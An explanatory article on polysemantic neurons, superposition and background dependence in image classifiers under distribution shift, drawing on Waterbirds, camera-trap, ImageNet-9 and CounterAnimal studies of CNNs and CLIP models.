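# Polysemantic neurons and distribution shift in image classifiers

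## Neurons, concepts and changed data

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "waterbird" or "landbird". Most current classifiers are artificial neural networks, which consist of many small computing units called neurons. Training adjusts the neurons' settings using labelled example pictures. Classifiers often lose accuracy on pictures that differ from those used in training, and there are three competing explanations for this. The first is that the network contains polysemantic neurons, which are single neurons that respond strongly to two or more unrelated things, such as a bird and the water behind it. A network that has mixed the two cannot easily separate the bird from the water. The second is that the network keeps bird and water separate well enough, and only its last step gives the water too much weight. The third is that backgrounds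 usually help identify the bird, so relying on them improves accuracy on most pictures but reduces it when the usual backgrounds change.

### From pixels to a label

A digital picture reaches the network as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for the strengths of red, green and blue. The numbers pass through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activity. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(2.5) is 2.5 and ReLU(−0.5) is 0. In a convolutional network, the standard design for pictures, a neuron takes input from only a small patch at a time, and the network applies the same weights at every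 position, so "neuron" here means a detector applied across the whole image.

Training starts from random weights. It compares the network's output with the correct label, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Nobody specifies what each neuron should detect, but Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, traced how the detectors build on one another from layer to layer in InceptionV1, a network trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. Early neurons respond to lines and curves. Later ones combine these to detect eyes, snouts and fur, and then dog heads. Others combine wheels and windows to detect cars.

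The final step is much simpler than the rest. If the last hidden layer has activities a₁ to aₙ, the final layer computes

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

for each label, and the label with the highest score wins. With two labels a single score will do: positive for one, negative for the other. This layer can only weigh and add. Whatever ought to decide the label must therefore already stand in the activities, in a form that a weighted sum can use.

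### The cat-and-car neuron

A concept is a property of an image that a person can name, such as "webbed feet" or "water". A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, either by one neuron or by a direction, which is a weighted combination of many neurons. A network's features may not match people's concepts. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions of a feature: any function of the input, a property that people can understand, and a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the last but did not commit to any. They hesitated to require that people understand the property because a network such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, may well rely on some chemical structure that nobody has named yet.

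A polysemantic neuron responds strongly to two or more unrelated concepts, while a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. Neuroscientists call the same property in brains "mixed selectivity". *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the earliest mention of polysemantic neurons in machine learning to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues on "multifaceted" neurons, with an example in the supplement.

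The idea spread through *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article about a way of drawing what a neuron responds to. The method starts from an image of random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would change the neuron's activity, adjusts the pixels to raise that activity, and repeats. On its own, this produces images full of fine, meaningless patterns that still excite the neuron, so the method also shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly between steps. Everything in the finished image is there because it excites the neuron, which isn't true of photographs. If ducks and ponds always appear together, the photographs that excite a neuron most will show both, whichever of the two it responds to.

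Each run of the method yields one image, which may show only part of what a neuron responds to. The article therefore added a term that rewards differences among several images generated for the same neuron. For one neuron, the images showed various kinds of ball, which is consistent with a single concept. For neuron 55 in layer mixed4e, they showed cats, foxes and car bodies. Olah and colleagues later described the same neuron as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

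Cats and cars might share some property that people overlook. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI safety, suggests sleekness and explains how to check it. A neuron for sleekness should also respond to snakes and ferrets, so these should turn up among the generated images. The images contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, but no snakes, ferrets or anything else intermediate between cats and cars.

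A neuron that responds to several things is polysemantic only if those things are unrelated. InceptionV1 has separate neurons for dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right, and a later neuron that responds to either. Both of the later neuron's triggers belong to one concept, so it is not polysemantic. It is easy to call a cat and a car unrelated, but much harder to say the same of a duck and its pond.

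### Why neurons mix

*Toward Transparent AI*, a 2022 survey by Räuker, Ho and colleagues of methods for looking inside neural networks, still listed the origin of polysemantic neurons as an open question, but two explanations now dominate.

The older one is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. Olah and colleagues found an example in how InceptionV1 detects cars. One layer contains a clean car detector, which responds to wheels at the bottom of its patch and windows at the top. The next layer has no such neuron and instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, even though the network had evidently already separated cars from dogs. They think this saves neurons for more important work and does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture, because a later layer can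 still determine which of the two was there.

A layer with n neurons can have at most n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions at almost right angles grows exponentially with n. Features that use almost perpendicular directions interfere with each other, because an active feature distorts the reading of any other whose direction overlaps with its own. Elhage and colleagues showed this tradeoff in a tiny network trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

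Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, derived a similar pattern mathematically for a different small model. In that model, the most important features each get their own dimension, moderately important ones share dimensions, and the least important are not represented. Both results concern toy networks on artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

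*What Causes Polysemanticity?* shows that neurons can also become mixed by chance, even when there are more than enough of them. Before training, the weights are random, so one neuron may be the best available match for two unrelated features. Training then strengthens both matches. With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, there are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a one in 1,000 chance of starting on the same neuron. About five pairs will therefore collide, even though there are 900 more neurons than features. The paper presents this mechanism as an addition to superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, accept the mechanism in simplified settings and conclude that finding a mixed neuron does not reveal why it is mixed. The cause matters for any cure, because widening a layer relieves a shortage of neurons but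 does not guarantee that unrelated features will start on different ones.

Neither account was developed to explain how networks represent birds and water, and neither fits this case perfectly. Superposition causes little interference between features that rarely occur together, like cars and dogs, but an object and its background occur together in every photograph. Shi and colleagues note that features which are often active at once may need separate directions, or may end up in directions that support each other, depending on the data and the training objective. It is therefore unclear from theory alone whether a network will mix the features of a bird with those of the water behind it.

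### Birds on the wrong background

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets later. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on data drawn from a distribution other than the training one. How well a model's accuracy holds up after a shift depends on which features the model relies on. A core feature, such as a bird's shape in a bird classifier, predicts the label in every distribution of interest. A background feature belongs to the surroundings and does not define the label, though it may correlate with the label in training. If that correlation can break in other distributions, it is a spurious correlation. Feature contamination is the tendency of non-linear networks to learn background features along with core features even when the background is unrelated to the label.

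The standard dataset for testing this is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They took photographs from a collection of 200 bird species that includes an exact outline of every bird. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins, pelicans and mallards, as "waterbirds" and every other species as "landbirds". They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a new background from a collection of scenes, showing either water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest).

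In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background and 5% on the other one. Bird and background together make four groups, and *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists their sizes. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water, and 56 waterbirds on land. The test set removes this correlation by placing 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background.

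Average accuracy hides the interesting failures here, because a classifier that looked at nothing but the background would be right on 95% of the training images. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over all combinations of label and background. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard network that scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. (Their average weights the four test groups by their share of the training set, or the balanced test set would already have dragged it down.)

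Some Waterbirds images, such as a gull pasted into a bamboo forest, look unlike real photographs. The validation set, which researchers use to choose their training settings, is balanced across backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues point out that a practitioner would usually have only a skewed one, which would make the choice harder and noisier. Some of the labels also appear to be wrong, since *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports separate results on a version with corrected labels. But a major strength of the dataset is that its makers know exactly what is bird and what is background in every image. It remains in use, for instance in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026).

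### One bird, three networks

The disagreement about causes is easier to see if we reduce each Waterbirds image to two numbers. B is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and W is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. The classifier predicts "waterbird" when its score is above zero. Here are three possible last hidden layers for it.

| Group | Training images | Case 1: score B + 1.5W | Case 2: neurons B + 1.5W and B − 1.5W | Case 3: neuron ReLU(B + 1.5W) |
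|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | −2.5 | −2.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 0.5 | 0.5 and −2.5 | 0.5 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | −0.5 | −0.5 and 2.5 | 0 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 2.5 | 2.5 and −0.5 | 2.5 |

In Cases 1 and 2, neurons can take negative values, which a ReLU cannot output. This does not affect the results, because adding 2.5 to each neuron's sum would keep it at or above zero, and the final layer could then subtract the same amount.

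**Case 1: separate neurons.** One neuron carries B and another carries W, and the final layer gives them weights of 1 and 1.5. A waterbird on land scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the classifier labels it a landbird. A landbird on water scores 0.5, so the classifier labels it a waterbird. The classifier gets the two large groups right, which is 4,555 of 4,795 images, or 95%, but its worst-group accuracy is zero. Both neurons are monosemantic, and B alone gives the correct class for every image, so setting the second weight to zero fixes all the errors. Last-layer retraining aims at this kind of repair by freezing all earlier layers and refitting the final linear classifier, usually on data balanced across groups.

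In Case 2, the two neurons carry B + 1.5W and B − 1.5W. Each responds to both bird and background, so someone inspecting them individually would call both polysemantic. A final layer that uses only the first neuron makes the same mistakes as in Case 1. But the mixing loses no information. The two neurons sum to 2B, so equal weights on both cancel the water, and last-layer retraining can find those weights as easily as it found the zero weight before.

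The mixing in Case 2 comes from a rotation. A change in B moves the pair of activities along one line and a change in W moves it along a perpendicular line, but neither line aligns with a neuron's axis. Scherlis and colleagues list such a rotation as a separate cause of polysemantic neurons, and Shi and colleagues exclude it from superposition because rotating back restores every feature intact. With only two neurons, the rotation is easy to see by eye. In a real layer, researchers may use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that rewrites the layer's activity as a few active units out of many, in the hope that each unit stands for one concept. Here they would hope to find some units that track the bird and others that track the water.

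Deleting mixed neurons, however, would badly damage the classifier. Suppose an engineer removes the first neuron because it responds to water, leaving only the second. The score becomes B − 1.5W. The waterbird on water now gets −0.5 and the landbird on land gets 0.5, both wrong, and accuracy on the training images drops from 95% to 5%. The classifier still depends on the background, but water now counts as evidence for a landbird.

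**Case 3: mixed and lost.** The layer has a single neuron, ReLU(B + 1.5W). The sum is −0.5 for a waterbird on land and −2.5 for a landbird on land. The ReLU turns both into 0, so no choice of weights in the final layer can make it classify the two birds differently. Moving the threshold from 0 to 1 corrects the landbirds on water, whose activity is 0.5, but the 56 waterbirds on land stay misclassified unless the classifier misclassifies the 3,498 landbirds on land instead. Neither more data for the final layer nor a more complex final layer would help. The repair has to be made earlier in the network, where the two birds still produce different values. Shi and colleagues give a similar example for superposition in the strict sense: three features share two dimensions at angles of 120 degrees, and when all three are equally active they cancel, giving exactly the same activity as an empty input.

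Adding one more neuron, ReLU(B − 1.5W), also fixes the problem in case 3, even though this neuron is as mixed as the first. The two activities then sum to 2.5 for both kinds of waterbird image and to 0.5 for both kinds of landbird image, so a threshold of 1.5 sorts all four groups correctly. A mixed neuron that destroys information therefore need not prevent correct classification if another neuron in the layer has kept that information. The layer as a whole must still separate the birds, and examining single neurons cannot establish whether it does.

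Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, and much of the dispute over distribution shift is about which of these cases they resemble. Those who blame mixing must assume something like Case 3, or a version of Case 2 too mixed for a final layer to separate, while those who blame the final layer must assume Case 1, or a version of Case 2 that a weighted sum can still separate. Those who think backgrounds are worth using despite the errors they can cause start from the fact that B can be wrong, which never happens in the toy example. If reeds hid the bird and B read 0, the classifier would have only the water to go on, and in the training data the water would be right 95% of the time.

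## How far image classifiers depend on backgrounds

Measurements of background dependence are more mixed than the Waterbirds example suggests. Nearly all the classifiers that researchers have tested lose accuracy when the background changes, but the loss ranges from about six percentage points to more than fifty, depending on the model, its training and how the background changes. In natural photographs, some apparent background dependence has other causes, such as poor light, an unusual pose or similar-looking species.

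### Animals at new camera locations

Camera traps are fixed cameras that biologists use to photograph wildlife when heat or movement triggers them. All the pictures from one camera have nearly the same background, while a nearby camera photographs much the same animals against a different background. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) used these differences to test how well a classifier recognizes animals in places it was not trained on. The study used 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, with 15 classes such as coyote and bird. Ten locations supplied the training images, along with test images from other days. Nine were used only for testing, and one was used to help choose the training settings.

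The classifier, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, mislabelled 19% of the test images from familiar locations and 41% of those from new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in both sets of locations, and Beery and colleagues thought differences in the mix were unlikely to explain the gap.

They then cropped each picture to a box around the animal, which removes most of the background, and trained a new classifier on the crops. Its error was 8% at familiar locations and 20% at new ones. The gap shrank from 22 percentage points to 11, but the ratio of the error at new locations to the error at familiar ones rose slightly, from 2.2 to 2.4. The results therefore don't show how much of the loss the background causes. The crops also still contain some ground and vegetation, and they make the animal larger in the network's input, which would help at any location.

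Moving to another camera can change the lighting as well as the background, because some of the cameras use infrared light at night and others a white flash. *WildIng* (2026), which still uses this dataset as a test, lists further difficulties: motion blur, vegetation in front of the animal, and animals so close to the lens that their proportions look wrong. Over longer distances, the species also change. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) attributed the sometimes catastrophic losses in performance in new regions to both new backgrounds and species missing from the training data.

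### Taking pictures apart

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, isolated the effect of the background by separating objects from backgrounds in ImageNet photographs. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. This dataset, ImageNet-9, has 5,045 training images and 450 test images per class. They then made versions with the object removed and versions with the object pasted onto a background from another photograph.

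Backgrounds contain a lot of information about the label. Networks trained only on pictures with the objects removed reached 40–50% accuracy, compared with 11% for random guessing. To test whether networks trained on whole pictures use that information, Xiao and colleagues compared accuracy on objects pasted onto a background from the same class, such as a dog on another dog's background, with accuracy on objects pasted onto a background from a random class. The paper calls the difference in accuracy the background gap. Both sets of pictures have unnatural edges from cutting and pasting, so the gap should come from the background itself.

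The gap depended heavily on the training data. After training on a larger version of the nine-class data, ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, scored 89.9% with matching backgrounds and 75.6% with random ones, a gap of 14.3 points. The same architecture trained on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet had a gap of 6.0 points. Xiao and colleagues tested two possible reasons for the difference. Training on finer classes reduced the gap by 2.3 points, and increasing the amount of data sixteenfold barely changed it. Xiao and colleagues did not explain the rest of the difference.

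Two other figures from the paper can make dependence on backgrounds look greater than it is. For 87.5% of objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the network output the background's class instead of the object's. But they searched many backgrounds for each object and counted the worst, so the figure doesn't measure how often such errors happen. They also found that about 35% of test images "require" their background, meaning that the network classified the whole picture correctly but failed when the object was pasted onto a random background. Some of these failures may have happened because the new background suggested another class, and others because of the pasting itself. The ResNet-50 trained on nine classes was about six percentage points less accurate on objects pasted onto matching backgrounds than on the original photographs.

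In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) studied the same effect in more detail. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled in the holes, and pasted in other objects that varied in how closely they were related to the originals. They tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers (which divide a picture into square patches and combine information from all of them), and CLIP (which learns from pictures paired with captions).

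Bersch and colleagues measured how closely two classes are related by comparing their weights in the final layers of ten trained classifiers. Each class has its own vector of weights, and two classes count as close if their vectors point in similar directions. Accuracy fell steadily in all 35 models as the pasted object became less related to the scene, dropping 9 to 19 points from the closest pairs to the most distant. When the objects were removed, six representative models still named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, out of about 1,000 possible labels. With the object alone on a plain or noisy background, accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs. The models therefore rely mostly on the object, but the background has some influence on all of them.

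The steady decline in accuracy appears only when relatedness is measured by how the classifiers themselves represent classes. When Bersch and colleagues ranked classes by WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, the curve had a different shape. Natural scenes produced most of the decline. In some scenes, more often human environments, accuracy rose as the object became less related to its surroundings. A network may therefore depend much more on natural backgrounds, such as lakes and forests, than on human environments such as kitchens.

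In most of the additional errors made by one vision transformer, few individual patches favoured the correct object. In a smaller group of errors, many patches favoured it but the final output was still wrong, so the errors evidently don't all come from one stage of the network.

### The worst group on Waterbirds

In Waterbirds, researchers can set the strength of the link between background and label as well as swap the backgrounds. Recent figures for ordinary training improve on the 60.0% worst-group accuracy of the original paper but still show a large gap. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, report 91.6% on average and 70.8% on the worst group for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, and *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* reports 93.6% and 74.9%.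 (The second average counts every test image equally, unlike the weighted average in the original paper.)

The gap between average and worst-group accuracy also appears in datasets other than the pasted birds. Yadav and colleagues also tested classifiers on MetaShift and NICO++, in which the context of an object changes. With ordinary training, average accuracy was 73.9% and worst-group accuracy was 61.3% on MetaShift, compared with 90.9% and 74.9% on NICO++.

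*Automated Background Swapping* includes a case where all 240 landbirds on water and waterbirds on land were removed from the training set, so the background predicted the label perfectly throughout training. Ordinary training then reached only 68.4% accuracy on average and 33.4% on the worst group. A classifier that used only the background would score 50% and 0% on the balanced test set, so the network had still learned something about the birds.

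Worst-group accuracy is an imperfect measure of background dependence, because a classifier can also do badly on a group that has few training examples, and waterbirds make up less than a quarter of the training images. Comparing accuracy on the same kind of bird over both backgrounds is a cleaner test. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports this comparison for OpenAI's version of CLIP. Accuracy on waterbirds was 88.3% over water and 70.1% over land, while accuracy on landbirds was 99.1% over land and 90.5% over water. Changing only the background therefore lowered accuracy by about 18 points for waterbirds and 9 for landbirds.

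### CLIP and the polar bear on grass

CLIP has one network for pictures and one for text, trained so that each picture's output is close to its caption's. This lets it do zero-shot classification, which means classifying pictures without further training. It compares a picture with phrases such as "a photo of a flamingo" and chooses the closest. CLIP did very well on altered versions of ImageNet on which ordinary ImageNet classifiers fail, and many took this as a sign that training on huge numbers of captioned pictures had largely solved distribution shift.

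Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, objected that those tests target the weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers, while CLIP learned from other data and may have picked up other spurious correlations. They therefore built CounterAnimal, a test for CLIP, from photographs on the nature website iNaturalist. They labelled the background of each photograph by hand and ran one CLIP model on all the photographs. For each animal, they called the photographs with the highest-accuracy background "easy" and those with the lowest-accuracy background "hard". They kept only animals for which accuracy differed by more than 5% between the two groups, which left 45 animals with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

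The CLIP model that Wang and colleagues used to select the photographs recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass. For vultures, its accuracy fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees. Over the whole dataset, it fell from 67.1% on the easier backgrounds to 37.0% on the harder ones. This 30-point drop exaggerates the problem, because they chose the photographs by that model's failures, including any that were due to chance. The other 20 CLIP models they tested are a fairer guide, and all of them did worse on the harder backgrounds, by between 9 and 24 points.

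Larger models had smaller drops. Among models trained on the same two billion captioned pictures, the drop was 20.0 points for a fairly small model and 10.6 for the largest. Increasing the amount of data fivefold helped much less, reducing the small model's drop by only one point. Replacing those data with a more carefully filtered collection of about the same size reduced it to 14.4 points.

Wang and colleagues also found that ImageNet classifiers lost less accuracy than CLIP on these photographs. They had selected the backgrounds for their effect on CLIP, so this result does not show that CLIP depends more on backgrounds in general. By contrast, *From What to How* (2025) used a test with ImageNet classes and known artefacts of the dataset, and found CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers. Each kind of model seems to have its own spurious correlations, so a test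 made from one model's failures will tend to make other models look more robust.

### Do some models miss the correlation altogether?

A remark in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, June 2026) appears to contradict the results on Waterbirds. The researchers had planned to use the dataset to test whether sparse autoencoders can separate out a spurious correlation. They left the test out of their final evaluation because their three models "do not seem to catch the spurious correlation in the first place". The models were DINOv2, which learns from images without labels or captions; a vision transformer (ViT) trained with labels; and SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP. The researchers gave no explanation or figures for the remark.

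Their scoring formula helps to explain what they must have observed. They trained linear classifiers on the models' outputs and computed

score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (balanced accuracy − original accuracy).

The original accuracy is that of a classifier trained on the usual Waterbirds training set, and the balanced accuracy is that of one trained on data without the correlation. The accuracy after removal is that of a classifier retrained without the autoencoder units that contribute most to the correlation. If the original and balanced accuracies are almost equal, the formula divides by a number close to zero. With accuracies of 94% and 95%, for example, a random fluctuation of one point in the numerator would move the score from 0 to 1. Dhimoila and colleagues called the score noisy and uninformative, which suggests that the correlation in the training data had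 barely lowered the accuracy.

In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) found large gaps for similar models. They tested CLIP and SigLIP 2, the successor to SigLIP, with two versions of the training set. In one, 95% of the birds had the matching background, as in the original dataset, and in the other all of them did. The table gives the models' worst-group accuracies in per cent.

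| Classifier | CLIP, 95% | CLIP, 100% | SigLIP 2, 95% | SigLIP 2, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, no training on Waterbirds | 51.3 | 51.3 | 50.9 | 50.9 |
| Linear classifier on frozen features | 61.6 | 24.5 | 67.4 | 21.9 |
| Linear classifier, then fine-tuning of the whole network | 72.6 | 23.8 | 70.3 | 19.4 |
| Last-layer retraining on balanced data | 91.3 | not tested | 92.2 | not tested |

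Dhimoila and colleagues kept their models frozen, whereas most studies of Waterbirds fine-tune the network, continuing to train all its layers on the birds. This difference does not seem to explain the contradiction, because a linear classifier on the frozen features of SigLIP 2 still got a third of the worst group wrong. With a correlation of 95%, fine-tuning somewhat improved accuracy on the worst group.

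The strength of the correlation has a much larger effect. When it rises from 95% to 100%, worst-group accuracy falls by 37 to 51 points, because every bird in the training images then appears on its matching background. Dhimoila and colleagues used the ordinary training set, so this cannot explain their result either.

The remaining possible explanations are the final classifier and the way its accuracy was measured. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised accuracy on the worst group above 90% for both models, so the final classifier matters a great deal, and two linear classifiers with different settings may well depend on the background to different degrees. Dhimoila and colleagues also compared overall accuracies, which can hide poor results on one group. If the test pictures have the same mix as the training data, only 5% show a bird on the wrong background. A classifier that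 got a third of those wrong and made no other mistakes would still have an average accuracy above 98%. It is unclear whether they used such a mix, but it would explain the remark even if the models were not especially robust.

For SigLIP and its relatives, the measured gaps should therefore carry more weight than a remark without numbers. It is less clear how much DINOv2 depends on backgrounds, because Zaazou and Thomas did not test it on Waterbirds and it is trained without captions, which often mention the surroundings as well as the animal. Its features may make the bird easier to use than the water, but someone would need to report worst-group accuracy to show this.

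The zero-shot results need a separate explanation because these models were not trained on Waterbirds and so cannot have learned its particular correlation. *Automated Background Swapping* reports a worst-group accuracy of 31.5% for zero-shot CLIP, compared with 51.3% in the table. Different versions of CLIP and different label wordings probably account for much of this gap, since "waterbird" and "landbird" are rare words that cover many species. Qwen3-VL, a language model that accepts images, reached 70.6% when explicitly told to ignore the background. A low zero-shot score can reflect difficulty with the task itself as well as dependence on the background.

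### Errors that have nothing to do with the background

The same doubt applies to CounterAnimal, which sorts natural photographs by background but cannot hold everything else constant. A vulture against the sky is usually flying with its wings spread, while a vulture in a tree is perched and partly hidden by branches. Some of the drop in accuracy from 88% to 42% may come from the bird's pose.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to separate these causes for one CLIP model. Their method groups image patches with similar content, blocks one group at a time from influencing the output, and measures how much this weakens the match between image and label. This yields a map of the regions that support the model's answer. They counted an error as background-driven when the regions supporting the wrong answer lay mostly in the background.

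By this count, few errors came from backgrounds. The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Backgrounds caused only 6.2% of the errors in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group, so they account for less than 1.5 points of the gap. About 60% of all errors on CounterAnimal were confusions between similar-looking animals. In one case, the model labelled a jaguar a cheetah while the map highlighted the animal itself.

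This count is probably too low, because it misses errors that occur when a helpful background disappears. For example, a model might not quite be able to tell a jaguar from a cheetah by the coat, but a forest background usually leads it to answer "jaguar". On a bare background it may answer "cheetah", and the map will show that this answer is based on the animal. The method then records a confusion between similar animals, although the familiar background would have prevented it. Agarwal and colleagues report a correct answer that depended on the background, in which CLIP recognised a water ouzel by the surrounding water. Without the water, the model might fail even if no part of the new background supported its wrong answer.

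They also ran a controlled test, in which the background seemed to matter far more. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place every object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a railway track and a kitchen. Accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points from the original photographs. Three classes showed little or no decline, while three others lost more than 50 points. The average drop may well overstate the effect of backgrounds, since an image-editing model can alter the object as well as the background, and some of the settings are far stranger than anything in a natural photograph.

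Estimates of how much of the accuracy lost under natural shifts is due to backgrounds range from a tenth to about half. The lower figure is Agarwal and colleagues' estimate on CounterAnimal, and the higher one comes from the camera-trap study, if we take the effect of cropping at face value. Neither figure is precise, but a method that removed all dependence on backgrounds would probably leave much of the loss in place.

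### When accuracy rises together

If much of the loss has nothing to do with backgrounds, improving classifiers in general might help more than any fix aimed at backgrounds. The strongest evidence for this comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), which compared many models' accuracy on new data from the training distribution, called in-distribution accuracy, with their accuracy on shifted data. The shifted data included satellite images, camera-trap photographs of wildlife, and variants of ImageNet and the small-image dataset CIFAR-10. In most cases, the two accuracies rose together and the models lay close to a line when one was plotted against the other, regardless of architecture, amount of training data or length of training. Several earlier benchmark papers had reported the same pattern, as *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) notes.

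The pattern means only that in-distribution accuracy predicts which models will do better after the shift. A model exactly on the line can still be 20 points less accurate on the shifted data. Miller and colleagues also found exceptions where the correlation was weaker, including some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10 and a dataset of tissue images.

Image classifiers that are more accurate on standard test images are often more accurate when the background changes, too. Xiao and colleagues found that models with higher ImageNet accuracy did better on images with random backgrounds, and also on backgrounds without any object. Their accuracy on random backgrounds rose faster, so the background gap tended to narrow. On CounterAnimal, CLIP models that do well on the easy photographs generally do well on the hard ones too, and Wang and colleagues fitted a line to the results. However, even the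 model with the smallest drop was 9 percentage points less accurate on the hard photographs than on the easy ones.

A benchmark can fit the linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy and still hide dependence on backgrounds. Suppose one classifier uses only the bird and is right 90% of the time everywhere, while another uses only the background. If 95% of birds in the training distribution have the matching background, the background classifier scores 95% there. If 92% have it in the shifted test data, the background classifier scores 92% and still beats the bird classifier. The classifier with higher in-distribution accuracy also has higher OOD accuracy, as the trend predicts, even though it ignores the bird. If the match falls to 50%, the background classifier's accuracy falls to 50%, while the bird classifier's stays at 90%. A classifier that depends on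 the background can therefore score higher when a shift weakens a spurious correlation without breaking it, and a collection of such shifts would make the problem look solved.

OOD accuracy can also fall as in-distribution accuracy rises. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that wrong labels in the training data, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to cause this. They found that spurious features can have the same effect by overshadowing the more complex core features. They also proved a lower bound on the OOD error of a linear classifier under certain conditions on the noise and the irrelevant features.

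Average accuracy can hide failures even on a test set with balanced backgrounds. *Automated Background Swapping* reports average accuracies of 93.6% for ordinary training and 94.3% for last-layer retraining, but their accuracies on the worst group are 74.9% and 90.7%.

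## First view: mixing inside neurons causes the failure

On the first view, classifiers fail under distribution shift because their neurons mix object and background features before the final layer can weigh them separately. This mixing could come from feature contamination during ordinary training or from interference between features in superposition. There is a mathematical proof that contamination occurs in a small network, and suggestive evidence that it occurs in large ones. Most of the evidence on interference concerns deliberate attacks on classifiers, not new backgrounds.

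### Students that copy a robust teacher

In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) first tested whether a better training target would make a network robust. As teachers, they used six pretrained networks that cope well with distribution shift, mostly versions of CLIP. For each teacher, they created a student with the same architecture and random weights, and trained it to reproduce the teacher's numerical outputs for each training picture (distillation). They then froze both networks, fitted a linear classifier to the outputs of each, and tested the classifiers on familiar and shifted data.

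The tests covered eight datasets. Five were shifted variants of ImageNet, including sketches and photographs of objects in unusual settings. The others were camera-trap pictures (iWildCam), tissue images (Camelyon17), and DomainNet, where the classifiers trained on photographs, paintings and clip art and were tested on sketches. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for iWildCam, where it gives macro F1, which weights every species equally. The ImageNet rows average the five variants.

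| Dataset and network | Teacher, familiar data | Student, familiar data | Teacher, shifted data | Student, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 70.4 | 69.9 | 39.4 | 31.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 72.3 | 72.3 | 45.3 | 35.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50x4 | 76.2 | 76.3 | 51.5 | 41.4 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50x16 | 80.2 | 79.7 | 60.6 | 48.3 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 79.4 | 73.6 | 57.6 | 37.1 |
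| DomainNet, ResNet-50 | 87.0 | 77.9 | 82.6 | 64.8 |
| Camelyon17, vision transformer | 98.2 | 98.3 | 92.9 | 89.8 |
| iWildCam, ResNet-50 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 32.5 | 13.8 |

The four ResNets on ImageNet give the cleanest comparison because each student matched its teacher almost exactly on familiar pictures. On shifted pictures, the students were 8 to 12 points less accurate than their teachers. They still did better than ordinary networks with the same ImageNet accuracy, closing about half of the average gap between those networks and the teachers. On DomainNet and iWildCam, and with the vision transformer on ImageNet, the students were much worse than their teachers even on familiar data, so part of their deficit on shifted data may come from poor copying.

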